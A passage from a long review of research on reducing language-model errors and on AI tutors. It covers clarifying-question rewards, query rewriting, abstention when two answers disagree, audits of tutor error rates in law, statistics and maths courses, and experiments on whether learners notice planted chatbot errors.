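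| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5% |

Only 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, so even a 26.0% rate of asking for clarification on clear questions produces many unnecessary requests. Given 100 user questions with the same mix, the fully trained model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones, making about six in ten of its requests unnecessary. Without the reward for useful replies, it would ask on about 12 ambiguous questions and 14 clear ones. Adding that reward improves the answers, but it produces roughly four more unnecessary requests for each extra useful one.

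The fully trained model asked for clarification far less often on general-knowledge questions unlike those in its training, at 5.6% for TriviaQA and 9.4% for an open version of Natural Questions. Li, Wu and Meng present this as restraint, but the model may also be missing many cases where it should ask, since many Natural Questions queries are underspecified.

Models may learn to ask only when necessary more easily if ambiguity has a precise definition. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on identifying what a speaker is referring to. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and did not ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.2% of a version that never asked. After training, one version asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions in 98%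 of cases.

Other reward schemes penalise different kinds of bad question. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the model loses 2 points if it answers before getting the missing details and 0.8 if its question misses all of them. It gains 0.8 for asking about at least one detail and 1 for covering them all. To discourage endless questions, the scheme also deducts 2 points if the model is still asking when the conversation ends, twice the penalty for a wrong final answer. *Asking What Matters* uses a reward designed for programming tasks, which falls when a question repeats another, asks for something the user has already said, or asks for something the user is unlikely to know.

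To use any of these schemes, researchers must know what information is missing or when a question is necessary. They can ensure this by removing details from complete requests or by using datasets with ambiguity labels. Li, Wu and Meng also trained and tested their models mainly with GPT-4o playing a cooperative user who knew exactly what the question meant. Real users may ignore a clarifying question, misunderstand it or give up.

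### Rewriting the question

A system can also reword a question before the model answers it, without involving the user. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested QueryBandits, a program that chooses among five kinds of rewrite: paraphrasing, simplifying, resolving vague references, adding detail and defining technical terms. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and answered the questions.

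The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. QueryBandits works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels the question for 17 features, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge.
2. For each kind of rewrite, the program predicts a reward by adding up weights for the features that are present.
3. In the most successful version, the program draws a random value for each rewrite from the range it considers plausible and picks the highest. It therefore sometimes tries rewrites that it is unsure about.
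4. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question, and the program updates its weights according to how well the answer matches the reference answer.

The researchers ran this on 16 sets of questions from 13 standard tests. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 68.1% |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2% |
| Always resolve vague references | 66.1% |
| Always add detail | 61.9% |
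| Learned choice that ignores the question's features (EXP3) | 75.6% |
| Learned choice that uses the features (QueryBandits) | 76.6% |

Cho and colleagues also report that QueryBandits beats fixed paraphrasing by 42.6% and fixed expansion by 60.3%. These are differences in "win rate", the share of questions on which a method earns a higher reward than no rewriting, not reductions in hallucination. The reward depends partly on wording, so an answer can earn a higher reward by resembling the reference more closely without being more accurate.

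The accuracy figures are also puzzling. EXP3, which ignores the features of the questions, beat every fixed rewrite on all 16 sets, usually by a wide margin. If questions arrive in random order, such a program cannot, on average, do better than always using the best single rewrite. The fixed rewrites and the learning programs may have been tested under different conditions, in which case the rise from 68.1% to 76.6% overstates the benefit of choosing a rewrite. The features seem to add about one percentage point, judging by the gap between EXP3 and QueryBandits.

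The choice of questions also limits the result. Cho and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original wording but got wrong in one to three of five paraphrases, and they tested the rewrites on wordings like these. When questions kept their original wording, rewriting rarely improved accuracy, and QueryBandits often learned to leave them unchanged. It therefore mostly fixes wording that causes errors, rather than questions that leave out what the user wants.

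A rewrite can't recover missing intent, because the rewriting model is given only the original question. To make "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" specific, the model has to pick a film. If it picks the wrong one, the answering model receives a clear question, and nothing in it prompts a request for clarification or a mention of the other film. Such a rewrite could lower semantic entropy while making the answer less useful.

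Always resolving vague references scored two points lower than not rewriting, but this is weak evidence that the rewrites chose wrong readings. The largest drop was on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of practical common sense, where accuracy fell from 71.7% to 63.9%. On BoolQ, a set of real search questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 57.4%.

The rewriting program also learns from reference answers, which a chatbot doesn't have when people ask it new questions. The accuracy figures don't reflect this limitation. A developer would need to train the program on questions with known answers and hope that the learned weights also work for new ones.

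### Answering several readings

If a question has only a few readings, the model can answer all of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, where documents support different answers for people or things that share a name. A reply passed only if it contained every right answer. GPT-4o-mini passed on 1.0% of the questions when given no documents and on 51.5% when given all the documents in one prompt.

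The researchers then gave each document to a separate copy of the model, which answered from that document alone. Another call to the model combined the answers into a summary, keeping those about different people and rejecting those it judged unreliable. The copies could revise their answers after seeing the summary, for up to three rounds. With this method, GPT-4o-mini's answers passed on 63.0% of the questions. Because one copy reads only the single page about the professor, that page is less likely to be overlooked among the pages about the basketball player.

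The gain was much smaller on RAMDocs, where some documents contain false information. The method raised scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the best result was only 34.4%. With 5.5 documents and three rounds, it can also take about 20 model calls to answer one question, instead of one.

A simpler option is to tell the model that there may be several valid answers. In *Factuality or Fiction?*, Patel and Anand (2024) found that such a prompt raised the share of questions for which the model gave at least two correct answers from 37.6% to 52.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 54.8% to about 61% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 93 questions, and the scoring looks unreliable. The automatic scorer found no correct citations from either model, but Patel and Anand checked 20 of Claude's replies on a related test by hand and estimated its citation accuracy at 55%.

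An answer that covers more readings also makes more claims. In the earlier example about rock in the Earth's crust, the model had a 90% chance of being right about each crust. If errors are independent, answering for both has a 19% chance of including a false claim, compared with 10% for a single answer. But the chance that the user gets the answer they wanted rises from 54% to 90%. An evaluation that counts replies with any falsehood would favour the single answer, even though most users would be better off with both.

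Neither study tested the still cheaper option of answering one reading and naming it.

### Abstaining when two answers disagree

In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested abstention on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

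The reported scores imply these results, to within about a percentage point, when the prompt said nothing about scoring:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right one. For Gemini 3 Pro, selective risk fell from about 28% to 13%. But plain accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would not use the check.

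The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With no penalty for errors, the prompt told the model to make its best guess. With a penalty, it told the model how much credit it would get for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as deducting points for errors. These are the average scores without and with the second answer:

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
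|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the second answer helped every model, even with no penalty. In the no-penalty case, however, the model was told never to abstain and instead chose the better of its two answers, so the small gains there come from having two attempts, not from abstaining.

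Abstaining can improve a model's score because wrong answers are penalized, even if the prompt doesn't state the penalty. When the prompt didn't include the scoring rule but wrong answers still lost a point, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust to it, and some models did so without any check. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

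The models did not adjust enough to higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

In a separate test, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5% when it was told to make its best guess. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had good reason to abstain on most of those questions.

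### What the abstention test leaves open

SimpleQA's questions are short and each has one right answer, so it is fairly easy to judge whether two answers agree. Two good biographies of Marie Curie will include different details, so a difference between them is not necessarily an error. A system would have to compare individual claims, as SelfCheckGPT does with sentences, and remove doubtful details without abandoning the whole answer. Kalai and colleagues did not test this approach.

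The scoring rule would need to change as well. The earlier biography with 30 claims, each 98% likely to be true, has about a 55% chance of containing no false claims. If one false claim makes the whole biography wrong and the penalty is 3, the model should write nothing, because 55% is below the 75% confidence needed to answer. If the same penalty applies to each claim separately, the model should include all 30, because each is well above that threshold. The SimpleQA experiment does not show whether models would follow a per-claim rule by leaving out only the claims they doubt.

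The check could also mishandle ambiguous questions. Like semantic entropy, it would count correct answers about the two Giants teams as disagreement, so the system would abstain when it should ask for clarification. It would also miss a misreading that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues note that their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining do not cover hedged answers, which are common in longer replies.

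The remedies match the failures as follows:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model lacks a fact | The model answers a reading the user did not mean | False or one-sided documents can mislead the model |
| Clarifying question | The question leaves out what the user wants | The model lacks the fact once it knows the reading | The user's time, especially for unnecessary questions |
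| Rewriting without asking the user | The wording confuses the model | The user's intent is still missing, and the rewrite may fix the wrong reading | Extra model calls and training questions with known answers |
| Answering several readings | The question has a few readings with short answers | The model lacks some of the facts, or there are too many readings | A longer reply with more claims that could be false |
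| Stating the assumed reading | The user can't see which reading the model chose | The reading may still be wrong until the user corrects it | A few extra words |
| Abstaining when answers disagree | The model guesses at a fact it does not know | The model repeats the same error or the same misreading | Lost right answers and extra model calls |

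## Audits of AI tutors: how often they are wrong

A tutor has to handle unclear questions and open-ended answers at the same time. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, analysed 900 conversations between teachers' chatbots and their intended users, mainly students. The median user message was nine words long. A student who writes "I still don't get it" hasn't said which step is the problem, and a "yes" in reply to a message with four questions could answer any of them.

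The tutor must also judge students' free-form writing, where a right answer can take many forms. Students often cannot check the tutor's reply, because they usually go to a tutor for help with a subject they don't know. They can therefore miss a false date or a misread question that a more knowledgeable user may catch.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a student is solving 3x + 5 = 20, for which the answer is x = 5. A tutor could go wrong in four ways:

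| Kind of error | What the tutor might write |
|---|---|
| False fact | "An equation like this has two solutions." |
| Wrong solution step | "Take 5 from both sides to get 3x = 25." |
| Missed student error | "Well done!", when the student wrote x = 6 |
| Correct answer marked wrong | "Not quite", when the student wrote x = 15/3 |

A model that can answer every question in a subject correctly can still praise a student's wrong answer or reject a right one. All four replies are false or imply something false, so they are hallucinations in the sense used so far. But many researchers use the word only for invented facts, so a study can report few hallucinations and many errors.

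A tutor can also misread what a student wants without saying anything false. Liu, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a practical question about the syllabus and gets a series of guiding questions, as if the student had asked about a concept.

### Solving problems and voting on the answer

An early audit tested only whether a model could solve the problems it was meant to teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 75 textbook problems to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Six undergraduates who worked on an online tutoring system checked its step-by-step solutions and rejected an average of 24, or 32%.

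The researchers then tried a remedy called self-consistency, a form of voting. ChatGPT solved each problem ten times, and the checkers kept the most common final answer, breaking ties at random.

| Subject | Wrong with one solution | Wrong after voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting removed nearly all the errors in algebra but only about half of those in statistics. If a model gets the right answer in four of ten attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other six, the right answer wins the vote four to one, even though most of the solutions are wrong. But if five of the six wrong solutions share a mistake, that mistake wins five to four. Voting therefore removes errors that vary but can miss those the model repeats, as can detectors that rely on agreement.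 The statistics errors that survived were probably repeated ones, although Pardos and Bhandari do not explain why statistics had more of them.

Voting also requires answers that can be matched. Solutions to an equation are easy to match because each ends in a number. Discussions of whether a defendant acted in self-defence don't end in a single value that can be compared, and they may stress different facts and cite different cases yet all be acceptable. If a tutor is commenting on a student's essay, a program could hold a vote on whether the essay's conclusion is right, but not on the explanation, which is the part the student learns from.

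Even in maths, the vote checks only the final answer. That was enough in this audit because every rejected solution had a wrong final answer as well as wrong steps.

### Judging law students' answers

Responding to students' own work is harder for an AI tutor. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (2025), Alimardani and Jane describe SmartTest, a chatbot they built and tried in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia in late 2023. It ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its hidden instructions were to give hints instead of solutions, and they included the questions and a guide to the correct answers.

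In the first three rounds, students worked through legal problems, such as whether the prosecution could prove that someone who took a bike had committed larceny. They had to identify each element of the offence, cite the law and apply it to the facts. In the last two rounds, SmartTest gave them a series of short-answer questions.

Alimardani and Jane read the conversations and counted those with at least one error. Errors included false information, confusing feedback and failure to properly correct a wrong or incomplete answer. They also treated it as an error when SmartTest responded "That's correct!" to a student and then gave a different answer as the right one.

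| Round | Type of question | Conversations | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem scenario | 39 | 43.6% |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 53.5% |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Short answers that needed some analysis | 26 | 26.9% |
| 5 | Answers of a few words | 32 | 6.3% |

Overall, 46% of the conversations about problem scenarios contained an error, compared with 16% of those with short-answer questions. This would fit with free-form work being harder to judge, but other things also changed between rounds. Students led the conversation in the first three rounds, and SmartTest led it in the last two. The researchers also improved the instructions over time, and from the third round they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. The difference in error rates between the third and fourth rounds, which used the same temperature, is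 small enough to be chance.

The most worrying errors were those where SmartTest missed a student's mistake. One student applied the rules of "extended joint criminal enterprise" where the right answer was "joint criminal enterprise", and SmartTest did not correct the mistake. Another replied "yay" to some praise and ignored the next question, and SmartTest called the reply "absolutely correct".

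Both errors in the last round came from the same question. Students had to name two aims of sentencing, "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". Two students answered "rehabilitation" first, and when SmartTest asked for the other aim, they wrote "deterrence". SmartTest accepted this incomplete answer. When other students began with "deterrence", it told them to try again or corrected them. The researchers had tested many possible replies beforehand, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence".

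Alimardani and Jane found fewer invented facts than they had expected, which they attribute to having supplied the content. Even when a model has the right answer, it evidently may not compare a student's answer with it carefully. Students also sometimes cited valid cases that the answer guide did not list, and the researchers often restricted the scenarios to reduce the number of acceptable answers.

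They later used six OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 to replay five conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly. Five of the six scored higher than GPT-4 on average, and GPT-4o gained the most, 2.0 points on a five-point scale. But o1-mini scored lower, and the scores for o3-mini's three attempts at one conversation differed by as much as 3.5 points. Five conversations are too few to rank the models, and much stronger ones have since replaced all six.

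### Answering law students' questions

SmartTest was not compared with a human tutor. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for a different task, answering questions that students bring to a professor's office. Sixteen American contract law professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote answers to a set of 40 questions. The Google systems could consult the course textbook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and flagged any they thought likely to mislead students or hinder their learning.

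Professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time.

The questions included hypothetical cases and questions of legal policy, which can have several defensible answers. Gemini's answers won 74% of comparisons on hypothetical cases and 77% on questions about a particular case or statute, so a more open question made little difference. These win rates measure preference, not accuracy, and longer answers tended to win. The systems also didn't have to find the mistake in a student's argument, which SmartTest had trouble doing.

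### Feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on students' answers. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took a mock exam with 38 tasks. The same version of GPT-4 that SmartTest used was given the instructors' solution and scoring guidelines and wrote feedback on each answer.

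One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and flagged anything false, misleading or confusing for a first-year student. A second researcher checked the flagged pieces. They found errors in 167 pieces, or 7.0%. The second check could remove false alarms but not catch errors the first researcher had missed.

| Student's answer | Pieces of feedback | With an error |
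|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 1,151 | 30 (2.6%) |
| Incorrect | About 1,238 | 137 (11.1%) |

Feedback on incorrect answers was about four times as likely to contain an error as feedback on correct answers. Students who answer incorrectly most need an explanation and are probably least able to tell whether it is right.

The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Thirteen tasks had none, while two had at least 30 each. In one of those two, the exam introduced a new table partway through a series of questions, and GPT-4 kept using the old one. An instructor who noticed the problem could fix it for every student by repeating the new table in the task.

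The other involved a formula for predicting what a household spends on its summer holiday. One variable recorded only whether the household had children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. In the researchers' example, the feedback put a 2 into the formula and gave the result as 945.36 euros. The formula gives 878.64 with a 2 and 945.36 with a 1, so GPT-4 probably copied the right result from the instructors' solution and attached a wrong method to it. A vote on final answers would have missed this error because the final answer was correct.

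### Errors that students can and cannot spot

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by how easily a student could notice them. The easily noticed ones include mistranslated words, feedback that used the wrong table, and the rejection of "0.3021 euros" because the model solution was "30 cents". In a question about who owned dogs or cats, GPT-4 added birds and fish. Such errors are mainly frustrating or distracting, although a student who is unsure of a correct answer might believe feedback that calls it wrong.

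Fluent but wrong explanations of a concept are harder to notice. Some feedback described the Spearman correlation as being for continuous variables, when it also works for ranked data such as school grades. Other feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. A beginner has no obvious reason to doubt either explanation and could carry the mistake into later work.

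The researchers do not report a total for each group. Among the common errors they list, the wrong table and the rejected currency account for 44 pieces of feedback, and the two misleading explanations account for 14. The researchers grouped the errors by their own judgement of what students would notice, and did not ask students to find them. Of the students who answered a survey question about the feedback, 93% called it useful.

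### Supervised tutoring in British schools

The lowest error rate comes from a trial in which a person read every message before the student did. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google trained further for teaching.

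When a student answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, LearnLM could draft messages to help. It received the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer, so it did not have to identify the misconception itself, which is much of the difficulty in judging free-form work. One of 17 experienced tutors then approved, edited or replaced each draft.

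Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with edits of one or two characters, which usually removed an emoji. Tutors most often intervened to change the pace, for example by letting a student move on after finding the answer.

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited and rewritten drafts and found five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all drafts. One draft gave the wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9. Another gave the student's choice as "certain", which the tutor changed to "impossible". A third contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".

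The 0.14% error rate is a minimum because it leaves out any mistakes in drafts that tutors approved unchanged. The five counted errors came from the 926 drafts that tutors changed, but the rate divides them by all 3,617 drafts. If 1% of the 2,691 unedited drafts contained an error, that would add 27 errors and raise the rate to about 0.9%. Tutors could plausibly have missed some errors, since most of them said that LearnLM's most useful feature was helping them support several students at once.

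Supervision also made an early mistake less likely to cause another, because once a tutor had corrected a draft, LearnLM's next message followed the corrected version. The trial is good evidence that LearnLM made few obvious errors on maths questions with known answers while a tutor was supervising, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform alone.

### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

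EduWild covers chatbots that worked without a supervisor. Liu, Xiao and colleagues collected the conversations through a training course for university and college teachers, who each had to build a chatbot by writing instructions in ordinary language. Some teachers shared their chatbots with students or colleagues. The 900 conversations took place on 35 shared chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. When the researchers exported the data, most of the chatbots ran on Claude models and the rest on GPT models.

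The researchers listed 29 failures and used the teacher's instructions to judge what each chatbot should have done. Two of them labelled 45 conversations by hand and settled their disagreements. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled the rest. To check the model, the researchers compared its labels on the 45 conversations with the agreed human labels. Across all 29 failures combined, the kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If incorrect content was as common in the sample as in the full set, only four or five of the 45 conversations contained any, so we can't tell much from this check about how well the model recognises false statements.

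To test a remedy, the researchers gave the ten busiest chatbots six new instructions, each addressing one of the most common failures. They also had each chatbot introduce itself and keep a list of what the teacher wanted students to do. They paid 200 American college students to act as users, half with the original chatbots and half with the modified ones.

| Failure | Real conversations | Trial, original chatbot | Trial, modified chatbot |
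|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step that the teacher required | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Not explaining what the chatbot can do | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Giving too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asking several questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Doing something that the teacher had forbidden | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |

"Incorrect content" covers false facts, miscalculations and wrong judgments of students' answers. Missing a student's error and marking a correct answer wrong also have separate labels, each of which applied to at most 10% of the real conversations. Failing to follow the teacher's plan was far more common than saying something false.

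All six failures became rarer in the trial. Asking several questions at once almost disappeared, while skipping required steps fell the least and remained the most common problem. However, the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave away the answer too early, a failure outside the six, rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. The instruction to ask less may have led the chatbots to answer too soon. In more than half of the real conversations where a chatbot gave away the answer, it had not first asked what the student knew or had tried.

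Incorrect content fell by about eight percentage points. The relevant instruction was to claim no more than the evidence supported, check the reasoning and admit uncertainty. But the chatbots received all the instructions together, including one that favoured shorter replies to broad requests. Shorter replies contain fewer claims, which could account for some of the fall.

### Comparing the rates

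The audits differ in task, model, judge and unit of counting:

| Audit | Task | Model | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardos and Bhandari | Solving textbook problems | ChatGPT, December 2022 | Six undergraduates | 32% of solutions wrong |
| Alimardani and Jane | Discussing law students' answers | GPT-4, June 2023 | The researchers | 36% of conversations with an error |
| Herklotz and colleagues | Commenting on exam answers | GPT-4, June 2023 | Two of the researchers | 7% of feedback texts with an error |
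| LearnLM Team | Drafting maths tutoring messages | LearnLM, 2025 | The supervising tutors | At least 0.1% of drafts with a factual error |
| Salinas and colleagues | Answering questions about contract law | Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, 2025 | Sixteen professors, blind | 3.5% of answers flagged as harmful |
| Liu, Xiao and colleagues | Various tasks that teachers chose | Mostly Claude models, some GPT models | A language model | 10% of conversations with incorrect content |

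The results from the law course and the statistics exam look very different, although both tutors used the same version of GPT-4 and had access to the right answers. Much of the gap could come from whether errors are counted per reply or per conversation, since errors add up over a conversation as they do over a long answer. If errors were independent, a 7% error rate per piece of feedback would mean that about 35% of conversations with six pieces contained an error, and a 10% error rate for conversations with four replies each would mean that fewer than 3% of replies were wrong.

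Four of the five later audits report lower error rates than the first, and better models are probably part of the reason. But the tasks also changed. ChatGPT had to solve its problems unaided in 2022, while LearnLM received an explanation of the student's mistake.

Only Salinas and colleagues give a comparable error rate for people, and their figure is a reason not to judge any of these rates against a standard of zero. A 7% error rate in exam feedback might be better or worse than a tired instructor's. The students in Munich would otherwise have had no individual feedback.

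The audits disagree on whether open-ended work leads to more tutor errors. SmartTest did worse on problem scenarios than on short answers, but the rounds differed in other ways. Herklotz and colleagues found no consistent pattern across calculation, knowledge and interpretation tasks, and professors liked AI answers about equally well on open and closed questions. In the statistics exam, feedback was wrong far more often when the student's answer was wrong, which suggests a different risk factor. A tutor responding to a wrong answer has to work out what the student was thinking, and a short or unclear answer may give it little information.

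## Studies of learners: what wrong answers do and whether warnings help

The harm a tutor's errors do depends on whether students notice them, as well as on how often they occur. A false statement may waste only a minute if the student notices it, or lead to a wrong answer on the next exam if the student believes it. Researchers have deliberately shown learners false answers to find out which happens more often. Others have tested whether a warning or a lesson about hallucination makes learners more careful.

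### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, 177 college students and adult learners took part. They worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they wished. They also had an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

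On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to do the work.

Herklotz and colleagues found that 7% of replies were false in feedback on a statistics exam. If a tutor made errors at that rate, a learner who reports 15% of errors would report about one of the seven false replies in every 100. Most students would probably do worse, because nobody pays them to look for mistakes. But some learners may have doubted a reply without reporting it, so the 15% may understate how many errors they noticed.

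The practice scores measure an immediate effect. Learners could use the chatbot while solving the problems, so some may have copied a wrong reply without forming a lasting misconception. A later test without the chatbot would show how much of the loss remained. The study was also a quasi-experiment. The researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random and had to adjust for differences between the groups, but a gap of at least 30 percentage points is still large.

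### Who missed the errors and who lost most

Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may see no conflict. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern when people used a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, and those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference.

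In the statistics experiment, non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors, but practice scores fell most among women and people who knew less about statistics. These groups can differ because a learner might doubt a reply without knowing the right answer, or believe it but still solve the problem from memory.

Tiffany Li suggests that instructors could wait to introduce such chatbots until students have learned the basics. The suggestion fits the finding about prior knowledge, although the experiment did not test it.

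### Wrong feedback in mathematics

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered randomised trial, produced a very different result. It assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on 12 maths problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, and the fourth received none. The researchers measured learning as the change in score on the same test questions before and after each lesson.

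| Feedback | Learned more than with no feedback? | Took longer and felt more confused than with no feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Not significantly |
| Half of it with errors | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| All of it with errors | Yes | Yes |

Learners whose feedback always contained an error learned more than those who had no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. Learners who saw more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, which supports the idea that they noticed them. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. However, the trial didn't vary how deeply learners thought about the feedback, so the rest of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

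The middle row, for mixed feedback, may matter most for real tutors, which are usually right, although no group received feedback that was wrong only 5% or 10% of the time. Learners who find errors in half the messages can't tell which ones to trust, whereas an error in every message gives them good reason to check the next. This could explain why the mixed-feedback group gained less clearly. It could also be chance, because a trial with about 63 learners per group could easily miss a modest benefit.

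The trial's summary contains contradictory statements about whether learners found wrong feedback useful. According to one, the group with constant errors rated its feedback more useful than the other groups rated theirs, but according to another, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Li, Song and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones, while the surprising result in the maths trial comes from comparing wrong feedback with no feedback. Both results could be true of the same tutor, since flawed help can be worse than correct help but better than no help.

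The errors may also have differed in how easy they were to find. Suppose a tutor tells a student to solve 3x + 5 = 20 by writing 3x = 25. The student can put x = 25/3 back into the equation, get 30 instead of 20, and see that something is wrong. The rest of the feedback, such as the advice to isolate x, may still be useful. A beginner who reads the false claim that the Spearman correlation works only for continuous variables can't check it this way and would need to look it up.

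Earlier research on worked examples makes this explanation more plausible. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites evidence that students can understand a concept better if they study and correct wrong solutions in addition to studying right ones. Students doing such exercises generally know there is an error to find, whereas most learners in the statistics experiment apparently did not realise they were looking at one.

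Neither experiment directly tested how finding an error changes what a learner gains from it. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same false reply and telling only one group where the error is. They could also test errors of omission, which leave the student with no false explanation to check. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), the AI tutor missed an existing mistake in 31.7% of 1,170 coded classroom cases.

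### A warning from a tutor that made no errors

If learners seldom notice errors, the easiest remedy is to warn them that errors are possible. Nagashima and colleagues tested such a warning with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The students practised solving systems of linear equations with help from Maddox, a cartoon fox. The researchers had written all the fox's hints and feedback in advance without a language model, and none contained deliberate errors.

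In each of seven classes, twelve students were shown a warning three times. It said that the tutor, Maddox, could make mistakes and told them to read its guidance carefully and think critically about it. The other students were told only to read Maddox's messages carefully. Because the tutor behaved identically for both groups, any difference between them should come from what the students were told.

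| Average per problem-solving step | With the warning | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

Warned students asked for about 45% more hints, but they did not make significantly fewer errors or take significantly longer. The evidence for the extra hints is only moderate, because the researchers tested three outcomes and a common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.017. The warning mentioned mistakes and asked students to think critically, and the other message did neither.

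Asking for more hints may not be a sensible response to the warning, since the hints came from Maddox, the source that students had just learned to doubt. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have wanted to clarify feedback they weren't sure about, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty, but acknowledge that students could also have been overusing hints. Checking a step in a textbook or with a classmate would have been a clearer sign of caution.

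Maddox made no planned errors, so the study can't show whether warned students would have caught more of them. It shows how students react to a warning when the guidance is sound. The effect on learning is unknown because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test and the researchers did not report the scores.

### Constant hedging and shorter replies

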